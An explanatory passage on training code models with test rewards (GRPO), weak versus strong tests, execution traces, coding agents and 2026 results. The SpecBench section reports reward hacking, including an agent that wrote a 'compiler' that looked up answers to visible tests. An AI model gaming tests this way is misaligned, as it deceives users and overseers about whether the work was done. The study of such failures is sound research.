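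### Reinforcement learning from test results

Tests can also change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from examples to imitate. Many code models use a method called GRPO, which works like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes several programs for the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. **Run.** A sandbox runs each program on the problem's tests, which the model usually can't see.
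3. **Reward.** A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. **Update.** The training program compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the parameters to make the better programs more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Leaving out the safeguards that limit how far the model can move in one step, the update tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \text{prompt}, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

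Here *N* is the number of programs in the group, *y*ᵢ,ₜ is token *t* of program *i*, *r*ᵢ is the program's reward, and r̄ is the group's average reward. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so *A* is +0.75 for each program that passes and −0.25 for each that fails. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method uses the same log-probabilities as ordinary training, but the model writes the programs and the test results determine how much weight each one gets. A single wrong sign therefore affects the weight of a whole program. The method doesn't identify the faulty token, but over many samples, tokens that appear mostly in failing programs lose probability.

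Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, applied this method to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model half as large again as GPT-J. Each task was a real bug report or request from a GitHub project, and the model could explore the project and edit its files. At each of 80 steps, it made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The researchers then tested it on tasks from projects it hadn't trained on, taken from a human-screened version of SWE-bench called SWE-bench Verified and from a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the trained models' scores averaged over three runs:

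| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| 512 original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| 512 audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

For the audited set, the researchers had removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, much as Chen and colleagues had dropped unsolved problems, did not work as well. Many of those tasks had faulty tests, but they had little effect on training because every attempt got the same reward of 0. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved harmed training more because they arbitrarily rewarded some reasonable solutions over others.

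Successful attempts can also become training text, as the tested functions did for Codex-S. Meta's researchers used rewards to train an early version of *CWM* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter code model, then trained a fresh copy on the early version's attempts that passed all the hidden tests. Over successive rounds, the copy's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. Without such examples, the copy had solved almost nothing because it kept making formatting errors.

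Some of the benefit may not require running code. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of reward in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. A reward based on a static check, which analyzes code for errors without running it, improved three of the four models they tried and cut training time by up to half for some. But a static check can't distinguish a correct palindrome function from one that compares a string with itself instead of its reverse.

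### When the tests are weak

If the only tests for a palindrome function used "aba" and "ab", GPT-J's function that compares just the first and last characters would get the same reward as a correct one, and the update would make the model more likely to write the wrong function. If no other program in its group passed, training would push the model only towards wrong code.

Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP problems. One copy earned rewards on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison five times, with 400 training steps each time.

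The copy with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on 292 new problems with thorough tests it scored 0.20 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the thorough ones.

A correct program can fail a thorough test. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, and the model made the same mistakes before training. The weak tests therefore seem to have let existing mistakes persist without adding new ones.

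*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), however, reports that mixing problems with weak tests into the training set made the model worse. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to ignore unusual inputs or to write programs that were too slow. Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, so the harm may appear only at a larger scale.

Stronger tests are the obvious remedy. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with 64 programs per problem from eight models. They removed tests that nearly every program passed and had a language model write new ones aimed at the remaining weaknesses. Over three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, and the share of programs that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Training on the result raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 4.2 points across four benchmarks.

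Stronger tests don't always produce a measurable gain. In the Qwen3.5-9B experiments, at least 26.1% of the distinct solutions that passed were wrong, typically because they broke something that the tests didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of these, but the trained model's scores hardly changed. Wrong solutions may also pass the benchmarks used to compare the models, so an improvement might not show in the scores.

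### Training on records of running programs

A test result says only whether a program worked. An *execution trace* also records each step, by listing every line as it runs and the values of the variables afterwards. A trace of the palindrome function for the input "label" might look like this:

```
def is_palindrome(text)       text = "label"
backwards = text[::-1]        text = ..   backwards = "lebal"
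return text == backwards      returns False
```

The two dots mark a value that hasn't changed. A model can learn from this text by ordinary next-token prediction, but to predict "lebal" it has to compute what `[::-1]` does to this string, which code without traces almost never requires.

Meta's researchers trained CWM on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. They collected the functions online, used another language model to generate some of the inputs, and recorded the variables at each step. They also traced the tests of more than 21,000 software projects and had a language model rewrite many of the traces as English explanations.

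CWM correctly predicts 94.3% of the outputs in CRUXEval, the set of short Python functions. It also had extensive reinforcement learning, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. Experiments that add or remove the traces are better evidence. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of newer approaches to code generation, reports that in such experiments, traces and records of work in real software environments can improve later performance on coding tasks.

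### Agents that run and repair their own code

A coding agent can run code during a task. As an agent, CWM has four tools for running commands, creating files, editing files and submitting its work. It can take up to 128 turns, and the result of each command becomes part of the text it reads before its next action.

Running the code would make it easy to fix GPT-J's palindrome function that calls `xrange`. Python 3 raises `NameError: name 'xrange' is not defined`, and replacing `xrange` with `range` makes the function correct. The function that compares only the first and last characters is harder to fix because it runs without an error. An agent would detect the problem only if it tested a string such as "abca" and compared the result with the correct answer, `False`.

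An agent can keep working until its program passes every test the user supplies, but the program may still be incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests of individual features, and hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test would do both in the same query.

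The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised the repeated attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent satisfies the tests without doing what the user wanted. In one of the clear cases, an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Many of the other failures could be unfinished work, since features that work separately often fail together in programs that people write too.

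### What models achieve in late 2026

Small open models now do far better than GPT-J on short functions, and one solves 78.0% of HumanEval+. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* ranks Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than GPT-J, among the strongest systems on HumanEval, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

Much of this progress may have come without rewards from tests. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares five base models, which have had the main stage of training but not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. They are larger than GPT-J and solve 60.2% to 73.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Some of those solutions may be memorized, since the highest-scoring model solved only 31.0% of LBPP, a benchmark designed to reduce contamination, though LBPP's problems may also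 be harder.

The size of the tasks has changed more. GPT-J wrote functions of a few lines, while Qwen3.5-9B fixes more than half of the problems it attempts in real projects. The strongest models have gone further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years. It also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours.

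In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. By October, the share was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about Anthropic's filing to go public.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Running code seems to have been important to this change, but Claude was also improving in other ways, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

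On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged which sessions succeeded, so the figure could be too high, but Anthropic's engineers have also had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often.

### What running the code can't show

A program can run without errors and still do something the user didn't ask for. If the model misread the request, the tests it writes can repeat the mistake.

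Running a program also shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tried, so a mistake like the one in the digit-shifting function can survive. Reading the code can sometimes reveal mistakes that tests miss. Anthropic had Claude review past changes to its software and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website before they reached users.

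The description can be at fault too. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems audit 2,001 bug-fixing tasks, and confirmed each suspected fault by running an alternative solution. In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected a solution that followed the description, often because they required something missing from the description. One task asked for a warning that a feature of the pandas data library would be removed. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that used pandas' exact wording passed. On another task, the model's successes rose from none to seven out of eight after the researchers added one missing sentence to the description.

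A wrong docstring is harder to catch than an incomplete one. Suppose it says that a function should accept parcels of up to 20 pounds, but the warehouse's limit is 20 kilograms. If a model follows the docstring exactly, the function will pass every test based on the docstring but reject parcels that the warehouse could take.
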